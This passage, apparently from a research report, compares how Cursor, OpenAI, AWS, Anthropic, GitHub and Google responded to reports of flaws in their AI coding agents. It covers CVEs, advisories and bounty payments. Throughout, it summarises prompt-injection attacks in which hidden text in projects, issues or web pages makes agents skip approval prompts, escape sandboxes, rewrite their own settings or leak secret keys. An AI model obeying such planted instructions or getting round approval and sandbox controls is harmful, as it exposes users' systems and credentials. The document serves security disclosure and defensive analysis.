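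This comparison is persuasive because the product, the precondition and the possible damage are all the same. Cursor could have pointed out that the older flaw affected anyone who opened a malicious project in Cursor CLI, while the newer one affected only users who had asked for a separate working copy. That difference might justify a score below 8.8, but it does not explain a finding of no security impact.

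The remark about workspace trust is hard to reconcile with Cursor's fix, which made the command wait for the trust prompt. Cursor may have meant that Manifold had not tricked or disabled the prompt, which would be accurate, since the command ran before the prompt appeared. But the user had no more control than if the prompt had been disabled. If a bypass must involve tricking or disabling the prompt, CVE-2025-64109 would not qualify either, because the tool server in that case started without any warning.

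The engineers who changed the product within three days seem to have judged the report differently from the triager who closed it. GitHub's handling of PromptArmor's report suggested a similar disagreement. The triager may have meant only that Cursor would not pay for the report. That is a reasonable decision for a bounty programme, but it is a separate question from whether users of the old build should be told about the flaw.

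The update also only partly fixed the problem. Manifold said that when it published, the command still ran outside the sandbox in current builds. A user who trusts a project and turns on the sandbox as a further precaution would therefore not get that protection, and has no notice from Cursor about this.

### What the bounty covers

Cursor's bounty is open only to researchers the company invites. On its public *Security* page, Cursor gives an email address and says it informs affected users of critical incidents by email, but it does not list rewards or exclusions. The forum post about Mindgard's report is the company's clearest public description of what the bounty excludes.

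Read literally, that description would exclude nearly every flaw Cursor has accepted.

| Flaw | What the attacker relied on | What Cursor did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54135 | Injected text from an outside source | Accepted the report | 8.6 |
| CVE-2025-64106 | A link and a misleading dialog | Accepted the report and fixed the flaw within two days | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-64109 | A malicious project | Fixed the flaw, which received a CVE | 8.8 |
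| Cato's two flaws | Injected text from an outside source | Rejected the reports, then accepted them | 9.8, or 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 |
| Mindgard's flaw | A malicious project | Called the report out of scope, then fixed the flaw | 8.8, from VulnCheck |
| Manifold's flaw | A malicious project | Fixed part of the flaw, then closed the report | None |

Whether an attack relies on injected text or a malicious project does not predict Cursor's decision. Cursor accepted a report of an attack using injected text in 2025 and rejected another in February 2026. An attack that relied on a malicious project led to a CVE in November 2025, but relying on one counted against Mindgard and Manifold the following year.

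Cursor could argue that it can reasonably publish a flaw without paying for it, because a bounty's scope only determines payment, while a CVE is meant to help users. That would explain how it handled the reports it accepted, but not why there was no advisory in Manifold's case or why Mindgard heard nothing for months.

Cursor may also have become stricter in 2026, perhaps because it was receiving more reports. But its security team reversed the rejection in Cato's case within days, and both flaws ended up with critical scores, which is evidence against a firm change of policy. The decisions may have depended more on who read a report. Cato got a different answer by writing to the security team. Mindgard's report was reopened after HackerOne reproduced the flaw, but Mindgard did not get an answer from Cursor as a result.

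No payments are known in these cases. Cato, Mindgard and Lisichkin do not mention being paid, and Manifold presumably received nothing for its closed report. Cursor may have paid for the reports it accepted, but it is unclear how much it would pay for an approval bypass in its products.

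## OpenAI's decisions on Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, comes as a command-line tool (Codex CLI), a desktop app and an editor extension. OpenAI discloses more of its rules than Cursor does, including its CVE policy and the terms of two bounties. It has accepted failures of both the approval prompts and the sandbox as vulnerabilities, though its documentation relies more on the sandbox. It fixed one serious approval bypass within two weeks, but the flaw's public CVE record appeared almost eight months later and still lists the fixed version as vulnerable.

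### Check Point's report and the late CVE record

On 7 August 2025, the security company Check Point told OpenAI that Codex CLI ran commands from a project's own settings, without asking for approval, as soon as a user started it in that project. OpenAI released a fix in version 0.23.0 on 20 August. Mill and Vanunu (2025) tested the fix and confirmed that it worked. They published Check Point's account of the flaw, *CVE-2025-61260*, on 1 December, more than three months after the fix.

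Press reports such as SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in OpenAI Coding Agent Could Facilitate Attacks on Developers* repeated the CVE number before it had a public record. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), MITRE, the non-profit that issues CVE numbers for products no other numbering body covers, had reserved the number on 26 September 2025. MITRE published the record on 14 April 2026, 237 days after the fix and 134 days after Check Point's article.

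The record does not show who requested the number, but it was probably Check Point, which had the number by December and whose article is the record's main reference. Besides that article, NVD's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail* (2026) links only to OpenAI's home page, not to an advisory. OpenAI's policy for assigning such numbers is dated 20 November 2025, eight weeks after MITRE reserved this one, which may be why the request went to MITRE. It is less clear why the record was not published until April. MITRE normally publishes a reserved record once someone tells it that the details are public, so perhaps nobody had told it.

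CISA, not OpenAI or MITRE, added the score of 9.8 on 16 April, two days after publication. The US vulnerability database had not made its own assessment. CISA assumed that an attack needs no action from the user, although the victim has to start Codex in the malicious project. CISA later scored another Codex flaw 8.8, making the same judgements except that it counted the user's action.

The dispute over versions comes from a single sentence. In the record's description, MITRE lists "v0.23.0 and before" as vulnerable, but Check Point had tested 0.23.0 and found it fixed. MITRE left the separate field for affected versions empty, so other databases had to rely on the sentence or on Check Point's article. They reached different answers:

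- GCVE's *GHSA-XRXF-JGV3-QMRM* (2026), a copy of GitHub's entry, gives 0.23.0 as the last affected version and lists no fixed one.
- GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) told users in April that no solution was available yet.
- Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting @openai/codex package* (2026) lists only versions below 0.23.0 as affected and recommends updating to 0.23.0.

Snyk's range agrees with Check Point's test. The conflict most likely arose when someone drafting the record mistakenly turned "fixed in 0.23.0" into "affected up to 0.23.0". MITRE updated the record in July 2026 without correcting the error. It does little harm to people with a recent version, since a scanner would wrongly flag only 0.23.0. GitLab's notice could have done more harm, because a cautious company might have banned a tool that OpenAI had repaired the previous August.

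OpenAI's fix stopped a project from redirecting Codex to settings the project specified, but it did not permanently end the danger from project settings. In January 2026 Mindgard reported two more ways for a malicious project's settings to run commands, described in *OpenAI Codex CLI Notify Field Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) and *OpenAI Codex CLI MCP Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026). Mindgard published both on 20 January, four days after reporting the first and one day after reporting the second. That left OpenAI almost no time to respond, whereas Mindgard had already been waiting over a month for Cursor to deal with its Windows flaw.

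### The approval setting and the sandbox

Codex has separate settings for when it asks the user for approval and what its sandbox allows. In documentation for an earlier release, OpenAI suggests turning off all approval prompts but keeping the sandbox on for some work, such as running many agents in parallel to answer questions. It advises against also turning off the sandbox unless Codex runs in an isolated environment. OpenAI therefore expects the sandbox to protect users when nobody is there to approve commands.

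Google made a similar argument about Gemini CLI, but its users had to turn the sandbox on themselves. According to a CVE record that OpenAI published in September 2026, Codex by default limits which files commands can change on macOS and Linux, so OpenAI has a better case than Google for relying on its sandbox. OpenAI mentions no such default for Windows in the record, and the approval prompt presumably matters more there.

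OpenAI also treated the sandbox as the boundary in its bounty rules for Code Interpreter, which runs Python code for ChatGPT. The rules called running code inside the sandbox "an intended product feature". Willison noted in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* that a researcher who claimed to have run code outside it had to supply evidence.

On 19 September 2025, OpenAI published an advisory on GitHub about a flaw in Codex CLI's sandbox, not its approval setting. Codex CLI could let the model choose the folder where the sandbox allowed changes, even one outside the user's project. OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025) lists a severity score of 8.6. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex CLI 0.39.0 and version 0.4.12 of the editor extension, and credited Tzanko Matev of Codetracer. It urged users to update "to ensure sandbox boundaries are enforced", according to GitLab's copy of the advisory text.

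One of the Cursor flaws that Cato reported five months later had a similar cause. It scored higher, at 9.3, under the same version of CVSS, partly because the scorers of OpenAI's flaw assumed that an attacker needed some existing access and some user involvement.

JFrog, a software company that can assign CVE numbers, issued CVE-2025-55345 for another Codex sandbox flaw, rather than OpenAI. The table lists Codex flaws that have a score in public databases.

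| CVE | Published | Control that failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54558 | July 2025 | Approval prompt | 4.1 |
| CVE-2025-55345 | August 2025 | Sandbox | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-59532, OpenAI's GitHub advisory | September 2025 | Sandbox | 8.6 under CVSS 4.0 |
| CVE-2025-61260, Check Point's flaw | April 2026 | Approval prompt | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-19590 | September 2026 | Approval prompt and sandbox | 7.3 |
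| CVE-2026-19591 | September 2026 | Approval prompt | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-19593 | September 2026 | Workspace trust, approval prompt and sandbox | 9.8 |

OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025) covers the oldest flaw, which has the lowest score. Codex CLI automatically approved a file-search tool even when it was run with options that made it unsafe. The scorer judged the attack difficult and the damage slight. OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) gives the sandbox flaw published the following month an 8.8, on the basis that the attack is easy and could lead to full control of the user's files.

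### The four flaws of September 2026

OpenAI's clearest statement on approval prompts is in *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), a CVE Program record that OpenAI wrote. Codex misclassified certain commands as safe, so it could change a file without asking for approval. OpenAI writes that the approval bypass "does not disable filesystem sandboxing" and that the default sandbox on macOS and Linux can block changes outside permitted locations.

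OpenAI still treated the flaw as a vulnerability, though it could have argued under its CVE policy that the approval prompt was only a second layer of protection behind the sandbox. It evidently considers the prompt a security control in its own right. But OpenAI also describes how the attack could continue if the sandbox allowed the change, until the attacker's code ran with the user's full access rights. It is therefore unclear from the record whether OpenAI would issue a CVE for a bypass that the sandbox fully contained.

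A team from Compass Security found the flaw and entered it in Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative. The Zero Day Initiative reported it to OpenAI on 2 June, according to its *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). OpenAI reserved the CVE number on 12 August and published the record on 1 September, 91 days after the report.

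Users may have had the fix for longer than that. The fixed desktop versions have numbers beginning with 26.519, which look like the date 19 May 2026. If so, OpenAI probably learned of the flaw at the contest and repaired it before the formal report, then waited more than three months to announce it. In that case it also did not reserve a CVE number early, although OpenAI says in its policy that it often does so once it has confirmed a flaw and begun work on a fix.

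OpenAI also promises in that policy that its public CVE records will link to related advisories, but the record for this flaw links only to the code change. The record is still useful because it lists the affected versions for each operating system, the conditions for an attack and a workaround. OpenAI gave no severity score, and CISA supplied the 8.8 a day later.

The other three flaws bypassed both the sandbox and the approval step. When a user opened or worked in a malicious project, Codex ran a program chosen by an attacker. In the most serious case, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) lists at 9.8, the user got no workspace trust prompt and the model was not involved. The sandbox confines commands that the model requests, so it did not protect against commands that Codex ran on its own.

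OpenAI added to these records that a developer who copies a project from a hosting site in the usual way does not receive the harmful settings, so the attacker has to deliver the whole folder by another route. The 9.8 score does not seem to reflect this limit. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) lists a score of only 7.3 for a flaw with the same precondition and much the same result. Debian's *CVE-2026-19592* describes the third of these flaws, which also affected Codex CLI.

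OpenAI accepted flaws that required a user to open an attacker's project. Five weeks earlier, Cursor had cited the same requirement when it closed Manifold's report.

A Codex flaw that OpenAI's own engineers find and fix may never get a CVE, because the company's policy covers flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes. The security company Aikido lists a flaw in the same kind of command check, fixed in version 0.136.0. Aikido rates the flaw medium, and it had no CVE when Aikido published its entry. The entry does not establish whether OpenAI's staff or an outsider found it.

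### A sandbox escape outside the bounty's scope

OpenAI relies on the sandbox but has rejected at least one report of an escape from it. The Zero Day Initiative, which also reports flaws to vendors outside its contests, told OpenAI on 24 February 2026 that a malicious project could escape the sandbox in Codex's environment for running JavaScript. OpenAI acknowledged the report the next day, asked for clarification in March and reproduced the behaviour by 6 April. On 13 April it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty.

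The Zero Day Initiative answered that it does not accept bounties and asked when OpenAI would fix the flaw. According to its advisory, *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), OpenAI replied the same day that the flaw "was not in the default Codex product surface". The Zero Day Initiative published the advisory on 28 April without a fix and advised users to restrict their use of Codex.

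OpenAI presumably meant that users had to turn on the affected feature themselves. That would put fewer people at risk and could justify paying nothing. But the escape could still harm users who had turned the feature on, and they could reasonably expect the sandbox to work there too. OpenAI's first answer, like Cursor's to Mindgard, was about payment, not a fix. In a separate 2026 case involving several vendors' agents, OpenAI replied that the sandbox had worked as designed.

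### The security bounty and the safety bounty

OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, and its *Security Policy* for Codex directs researchers there. The security bounty originally paid from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones, according to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI has since raised the maximum to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". Most approval bypasses would probably earn far less than the maximum.

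On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for harmful behaviour that does not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). DIGIT, a technology news site, names Codex among the products covered. OpenAI's announcement does not give a maximum reward.

| | Security bounty | Safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Flaws in OpenAI's software and infrastructure | Misuse of AI products and harmful actions by agents |
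| Likely Codex example | Codex skips a required approval prompt because of a coding error | Hidden text reliably makes Codex leak a user's data |

To qualify for the safety bounty with a prompt injection, a researcher must show that an attacker's text can make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and that the attack works at least half the time. For other harmful actions by an agent, the researcher must show "plausible and material harm". The programme also covers outside tools that an agent connects to, if researchers follow the terms of the companies that run them. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to private programmes on particular kinds of harmful content.

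OpenAI directs reports of access beyond a user's authorised permissions to its security bounty. The flaw Check Point found would clearly belong there, because Codex ran the commands at startup and the attacker didn't need to manipulate the model. CVE-2026-19591 is a less clear case, because the attack relied on a fault in Codex's command check but also required the model to follow instructions in a malicious project.

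The 50% rule would be a poor fit for such a flaw. If the model followed the hidden instructions in one attempt out of five, the report would not meet the rule even if the command check failed every time. The success rate could also change when OpenAI released a new model, even if the check had not been fixed. And an attacker who plants instructions in a popular project can reach many users, so even a low success rate could do considerable damage. A researcher who finds such a flaw would do better to report the faulty check to the security bounty and present the prompt injection as the way to reach it.

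OpenAI's CVE decisions support that approach. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026) records that OpenAI issued a CVE in July 2026 for a flaw in the Codex desktop app that could leak secrets from a session. The attack depended on prompt injection, but the app made it possible by automatically loading remote images in the model's answers. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes model misbehaviour, but the company accepted responsibility for software that let that misbehaviour leak data.

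## AWS's decisions on Amazon Q Developer and Kiro

AWS makes two coding agents. Amazon Q Developer is a plugin for VS Code, Visual Studio, Eclipse and the JetBrains editors, and Kiro is a separate editor that AWS released on 15 July 2025. In 2025 AWS refused to issue CVEs for approval bypasses in both products, but in 2026 it issued several for flaws with much the same effect, without changing its written rules on CVEs. AWS has since announced the end of support for Amazon Q Developer (Sharma, *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*), so future reports will probably concern Kiro.

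### The Amazon Q report of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Rehberger, who also reported flaws in Copilot and Antigravity, told AWS that hidden text in a project file could make Amazon Q run harmful commands without an approval prompt. Amazon Q had classed certain commands as read-only, although they could also start other programs. AWS released a fix on 17 July. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* says AWS fixed the flaw "quietly", and Rehberger had to read the code changes to work out what AWS had done.

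Amazon asked Rehberger to hold back his article so that it could assign a CVE and both sides could publish together. About four weeks later, AWS told him that the attack "first requires system compromise" and would not get a CVE. He published his account the next day and wrote that he did not know what AWS meant.

AWS's phrase is hard to reconcile with the attack Rehberger demonstrated, in which a developer copies a project and asks Amazon Q to explain one of its files. At that point the attacker controls only some text in a file on the computer. AWS may have reasoned that an attacker must first get a file onto the developer's machine, though developers routinely copy such files themselves. Rehberger also pointed out that the text could reach the model through a tool's output.

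The refusal fits poorly with AWS's own rules too. In the version that AWS posted on HackerOne on 23 July 2025, a flaw must meet three conditions to get a CVE:

- It affects a product that is available to customers.
- Customers have to act or assess the risk, or a valid vulnerability is likely to become public.
- It scores at least 4.0 under CVSS.

Rehberger's flaw seems to meet all of them. The plugin had more than a million downloads, and he was about to publish. He considered the flaw's impact equal to CVE-2025-53773, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft scored 7.8. AWS could therefore refuse consistently only if it denied that this was a valid vulnerability. The closest exclusion in its rules covers flaws found by compromising a customer's or employee's account, which Rehberger had not done.

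AWS did issue a CVE for another Amazon Q problem that month. Someone had inserted malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the VS Code plugin, but a syntax error kept it from working. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) links the insertion to an access token with the wrong permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) lists a CVSS version 3 score of 4.0, which is AWS's minimum.

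AWS warned customers that a released version had been tampered with, although the added code did not work. Tampering with a released product is serious even when it fails, and customers had to remove the affected version. But AWS did not warn them about the approval bypass, which did work. It told them to install version 1.85.0, which by Rehberger's account also fixed the bypass.

On 5 July Rehberger had sent AWS a second report, about instructions written in characters that people cannot see but the model can read. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* says that AWS directed him to its HackerOne programme, which did not cover its AI products until a few days later. AWS marked the flaw as resolved on 8 August and said it would not publish an advisory or a CVE.

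On Kiro's release day, Rehberger reported that hidden instructions could make the agent change its own settings and run an attacker's code. AWS fixed the flaw within about three weeks, again without issuing a CVE, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*. Three refusals to issue a CVE in one summer look more like the result of a general view of prompt injection than one employee's mistake.

### The bulletin of October 2025

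AWS partly changed its position on 7 October 2025, almost twelve weeks after the first fix. Its bulletin AWS-2025-019, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), lists four of Rehberger's articles and gives the affected and fixed versions. AWS thanked Embrace The Red, HiddenLayer and MaccariTA for working with it on coordinated disclosure. It cited no CVE for any of the flaws.

The bulletin no longer mentions system compromise, but AWS still described the attacks as harder than Rehberger did. AWS said the Amazon Q attack he reported on 4 July required an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file". The developer meant to open the file, but did not know it was malicious and had only asked for an explanation of it. For the Kiro flaw, AWS said the attacker needed "local system access to inject instructions", which may be what it meant by system compromise in August. In Rehberger's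 account, the attacker needs no such access, because the instructions could arrive in source code the developer got from someone else.

A third attack could leak data from Amazon Q, but AWS's description of it is confusing. AWS says the developer had to accept a suggestion that came from the injected text, but also that the command could send data out without confirmation. AWS does not explain what the developer accepted.

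For every flaw on the list, though, AWS acknowledged that the agent could act without "Human-in-the-Loop" confirmation, its term for an approval prompt. Each fix added that confirmation, so AWS was in effect telling customers to update to get a missing control. It also referred them to its "shared responsibility models", and Cursor made the same argument nine months later about Mindgard's flaw.

Before the fix, Kiro failed to prompt users about these changes in either Supervised or Autopilot mode. Afterwards, it prompted them only in Supervised mode. AWS evidently regards Autopilot as an auto-approve mode whose users have agreed to such changes.

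The bulletin also lists Kiro 0.1.42 as the affected version, although it says elsewhere that 0.1.42 contains the fix. This error could mislead administrators. MITRE's record of the Codex flaw that Check Point found has a similar mistake. Without CVEs, scanning software could not flag old copies of Amazon Q Developer or Kiro.

### Wiz's report and CVE-2026-12957

AWS handled a report from Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, differently. On 20 April 2026, Wiz told AWS that Amazon Q started tool servers named in a project's files without asking the user. Those servers could then use the user's cloud credentials. AWS acknowledged the report that day and released a fix on 12 May, according to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*. AWS published a bulletin and CVE-2026-12957 on 23 June, three days before Wiz's article. The Hacker News (2026) gives the vulnerability's severity score as 8.5.

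AWS and Wiz disagree about what the victim had to do. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". Wiz says there was "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check". AWS may have meant the editor's prompt about trusting a new folder, while Wiz may have meant that Amazon Q itself had no check. Since the fix, Amazon Q warns about an untrusted tool server and lets the developer reject its command. This supports Wiz on the more important question of consent, because the new step would add little if trusting the folder had been enough.

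AWS issued the CVE despite the workspace trust requirement, which it mentioned in the bulletin. Microsoft had refused Tenable's report because of workspace trust. The requirement also carries little weight in the AWS score, which rates the user's involvement as "passive", according to The Hacker News.

Automatic updates also don't explain why Wiz's flaw got a CVE and Rehberger's did not. An AWS spokesperson said in SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* that the faulty component updates itself unless a customer's network prevents it, so most customers did not have to do anything. Under AWS's rules, Wiz's flaw must then have qualified for a CVE either because some customers' networks blocked the update or because Wiz planned to publish, which Rehberger had also planned to do.

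Version 1.65.0 of that component fixes the flaw Wiz found, but AWS told customers to install 1.69.0, which also fixes CVE-2026-12958. That second flaw could let a malicious project write files outside the folder the user had trusted.

### A different flaw or a different policy

The two Amazon Q cases differ in whether the attack depended on the model. Rehberger's attack worked only if the model followed hidden instructions, whereas in Wiz's case Amazon Q itself read a settings file and started the program. AWS could defend both decisions if it reserved CVEs for flaws that do not depend on the model.

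Some of AWS's other decisions in 2026 fit that rule. In March it published a CVE for a flaw that let a malicious project run code when a user opened it, which AWS describes in *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026). Another, CVE-2026-5429, covers code hidden in the name of a colour theme, and AWS says the user had to trust the project first in that case too.

But a Kiro flaw that AWS announced on 2 June 2026 does not fit this pattern. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes crafted instructions that make the agent write to files Kiro later executes. The flaw closely resembles the one Rehberger reported in Kiro in July 2025.

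| | Kiro flaw reported in July 2025 | CVE-2026-10591 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Changed settings files so that an attacker's code ran | Wrote to files whose contents run automatically |
| What the attacker needed, according to AWS | "Local system access" | No access or account, only crafted instructions |
| Public notice | Bulletin without a CVE | Bulletin with a CVE |
| Score | None | 8.8 |

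Tenable's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) shows that the 8.8 severity score assumes the attacker works over a network, has no account, and needs the user to take some action. AWS had called almost the same attack local eight months earlier. The two flaws may be related, because the 2025 fix left Autopilot users without a prompt, but AWS does not say which mode the 2026 flaw affected.

AWS had also recognised a failed approval prompt as a vulnerability in May. Its *CVE-2026-9255* (2026) describes how crafted text could make Kiro CLI, the command-line version, run tools "without user approval". AWS attributed that attack to a "local actor", so by then it no longer treated local access as a reason to withhold a CVE.

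The written policy did not change in the meantime. When AWS launched its disclosure programme in September 2024, The Stack reported the same conditions that appear in AWS's current rules, *Vulnerability Reporting*, including the minimum score of 4.0. AWS most likely began to interpret "valid vulnerability" more broadly between October 2025 and June 2026, but it has not explained why.

In July 2026, researchers from Intezer and Kodem Security showed that a web page with hidden instructions could make Kiro change its settings and run an attacker's program without approval. Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, calls the approval step "the security boundary". Smith reports in *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* that AWS fixed the flaw but did not assign it a CVE.

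That looks like a return to AWS's 2025 practice, but AWS may have considered the flaw part of the June one, CVE-2026-10591. The researchers confirmed it in two versions older than 0.11, the release that fixed the June flaw, and found it fixed in 0.11.130. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) also lists the settings file involved among those for the June flaw. Under its programme rules, AWS treats several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause as a single report.

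In the other case, Mindgard found a data leak in Kiro. A malicious project could make the agent send out sensitive files once the user had opened the project in a particular way and typed any message. An Amazon spokesperson told The Hacker News that the company had fixed the flaw in its update of 15 January 2026, shortly after the report. The flaw still had no CVE when Mindgard published its findings in late August. The fix was in version 0.8.140, which also fixed the colour theme flaw, for which AWS did publish a bulletin.

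About two weeks after Mindgard's article, a CVE appeared for a leak through the same Kiro feature. stack.watch's *Kiro Ide Aws Kiro Ide* lists it as CVE-2026-89332, published on 11 September with a score of 5.5. It may be a different flaw, since the version number in the entry does not match Mindgard's account. If it is the same one, AWS issued the CVE only after the flaw became public, although its rules also allow CVEs for flaws that might become public.

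### What AWS pays

AWS's public vulnerability disclosure programme does not pay for reports, as Ryan Nolette of AWS confirmed to The Stack at its launch. The rules mention only "non-monetary rewards" such as merchandise and credits for Amazon's merchandise store. Nolette said that participants can earn nominations to a private, invitation-only AWS bug bounty. Amazon's job notice for a *Security Engineer, AWS Bug Bounty* also refers to the team's "reward structures". AWS has not published how much the private bounty pays or said whether it covers Amazon Q and Kiro.

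Amazon has a separate public bounty programme that pays up to $25,000, according to The Stack. CyberScoop reports that it has awarded more than $55,000 for 30 AI-related vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,800 each on average. But the programme's rules list AWS as "strictly out of scope", so a researcher could not have claimed a reward there for the Amazon Q or Kiro flaws.

A researcher without an invitation can therefore expect little from AWS beyond public credit and a CVE. Rehberger received neither until the October bulletin credited his site. AWS also asks researchers to stay silent about a flaw until the company has fixed it and, if necessary, informed customers.

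## What vendors decided and paid when they received the same attack

AWS refused a CVE for one Kiro flaw in 2025 and issued one for an almost identical flaw in 2026. Because a single vendor's decisions can vary that much, comparing vendors that received different flaws from different people is risky. Several research teams have sent the same attack, or closely related ones, to more than one vendor. Those cases allow a fairer comparison, though differences between the products can still justify different decisions.

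### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, who also reported the flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox, published the best-known case, *Comment and Control*, on 15 April 2026. It shows that an outsider could make an AI agent reveal a project's secret access keys by planting instructions in a pull request (a proposed change to the project) or an issue (a bug report or request). Guan first found the problem in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test two other agents on GitHub: Google's packaged version of Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot coding agent.

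All three agents work without a person present to answer approval prompts. Anthropic's tool started Claude without restricting which tools it could use, so the attack there exploited a missing control more than a broken one. GitHub had added three extra protections against key theft to Copilot, but Guan got past all of them.

Anthropic scored its flaw 9.3, later raised that to 9.4, which counts as critical, and paid $100. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the score, because a tool that reads strangers' pull requests will eventually receive hostile text, and Anthropic's own score reflects how much damage that text could do.

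The payment matches the $100 documentation reward in the bounty rules that Anthropic published three weeks after Guan's article. After Guan's report, Anthropic added security advice to the tool's documentation, but it also changed the software by blocking a command that the attack had used.

GitHub closed Guan's report as informative. It said that the flaw was a known issue and that it could not reproduce it, two reasons that are hard to reconcile. It also told him that the issue "does not present a significant security risk". GitHub had used the same words in its reply to PromptArmor about Copilot CLI in February, so this looks like a stock reply.

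Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had written a filter to keep keys away from the agent's commands. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him $500. It still described the flaw as an architectural limitation that it had already identified, and presented the money as thanks for a report that "sparked some great internal discussions". Under a rule GitHub announced a month later, the same report might earn only merchandise.

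Google accepted the Gemini CLI report and paid $1,337. Guan quotes no explanation from Google and gives no severity rating for either Google's flaw or GitHub's.

Google paid the most, but its fix may have been the weakest. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google had added protective instructions to the text the model receives before each task but had not changed the agent's tools. This fix works only if the model obeys Google's instructions over the attacker's. Guan thought his method would also still work against Anthropic's tool in principle, because Anthropic had blocked one command instead of granting only the tools that a security review needs. He did not try to fully bypass Anthropic's fix.

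Nine days after Guan's article, Google issued a fix that let projects limit Gemini CLI in roughly the way he had recommended. Google's advisory gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, but Google did not link the fix to his report.

*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or published an advisory for Guan's findings by mid-April. Guan told Lyons he knew some users were still on vulnerable versions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* also criticizes the vendors for not disclosing the flaws.

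The criticism applies most to Anthropic and Google, because projects can pin those companies' tools to one version and may keep an old one for months. Copilot's coding agent runs on GitHub's servers, where GitHub can change it for everyone at once. Even so, a notice from GitHub could have prompted projects to look for hidden text in issues they had already assigned to Copilot, as Guan advises.

### What differed between the three agents

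Differences between the products may explain some of the difference in payment. Anyone could attack the Gemini CLI package by filing an issue and commenting on it, and the workflow started without any action from the victim. The attack on Anthropic's tool also started automatically, but it arrived in a pull request. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from outsiders' copies of the project. The attack therefore worked only if the victim had relaxed that default, which Guan says some projects do.

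The attack on Copilot required a person to assign the malicious issue to the agent, but that person could not see the hidden instructions, so this step offered little protection. The attack also exposed four credentials and defeated more safeguards than either of the other two attacks.

Google could reasonably pay more than Anthropic because its users were exposed under the default settings, but the facts do not explain why it paid more than thirteen times as much. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it had itself rated critical, at 9.4, so it was not rewarding severity. GitHub's reward is also low if the aim is to pay researchers to test its defences, because Guan had defeated three that GitHub built to stop this kind of attack.

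### Pillar's seven findings

Pillar Security began publishing a set of related findings on 20 July 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways an agent could act outside its sandbox or skip an approval step in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI or Antigravity. In most cases, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on that file.

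The table shows where things stood when Pillar published. A dash means Pillar reported nothing for that item. The 8.5 comes from the CVE entry for that flaw.

| Product and weak point | Fix | Severity | Reward | CVE or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity: macOS sandbox rules | – | Downgraded by Google | – | – |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI: a background service outside the sandbox | Fixed | – | – | One GitHub advisory |
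| Cursor: Python extension | Fixed | – | – | GitHub advisory |
| Cursor: version-control folders | Version 3.0.0 | – | – | Awaiting a CVE |
| Codex CLI: built-in allowlist | Version 0.95.0 | High | Paid, amount undisclosed | Awaiting a CVE |
| Cursor: automatic project commands | Version 3.0.0 | 8.5 | – | CVE-2026-48124 and a GitHub advisory |
| Antigravity: project task settings | – | Downgraded by Google | – | – |

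In the second row, one weakness affected products from OpenAI, Cursor and Google. Pillar lists a single advisory for all three and does not separate the vendors' answers, so it is unclear whether they judged the weakness the same way. Separate answers would probably make this the most useful row.

Google downgraded both Antigravity reports for nearly the same reason. It accepted each as a valid vulnerability but considered the flaw difficult to exploit. For the sandbox report, it explained that an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Google praised the "exceptional quality" of both reports, so it evidently didn't downgrade them for poor evidence.

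Google put both Antigravity flaws under "Normal Google Applications" and "Other valid security vulnerabilities", which are not among the three product tiers of its AI programme. It may therefore have assessed them under its general bounty rules, even though it had handled Lisichkin's earlier Antigravity report through the AI programme. If so, a researcher who finds an approval bypass in Antigravity cannot rely on the AI programme's published amounts.

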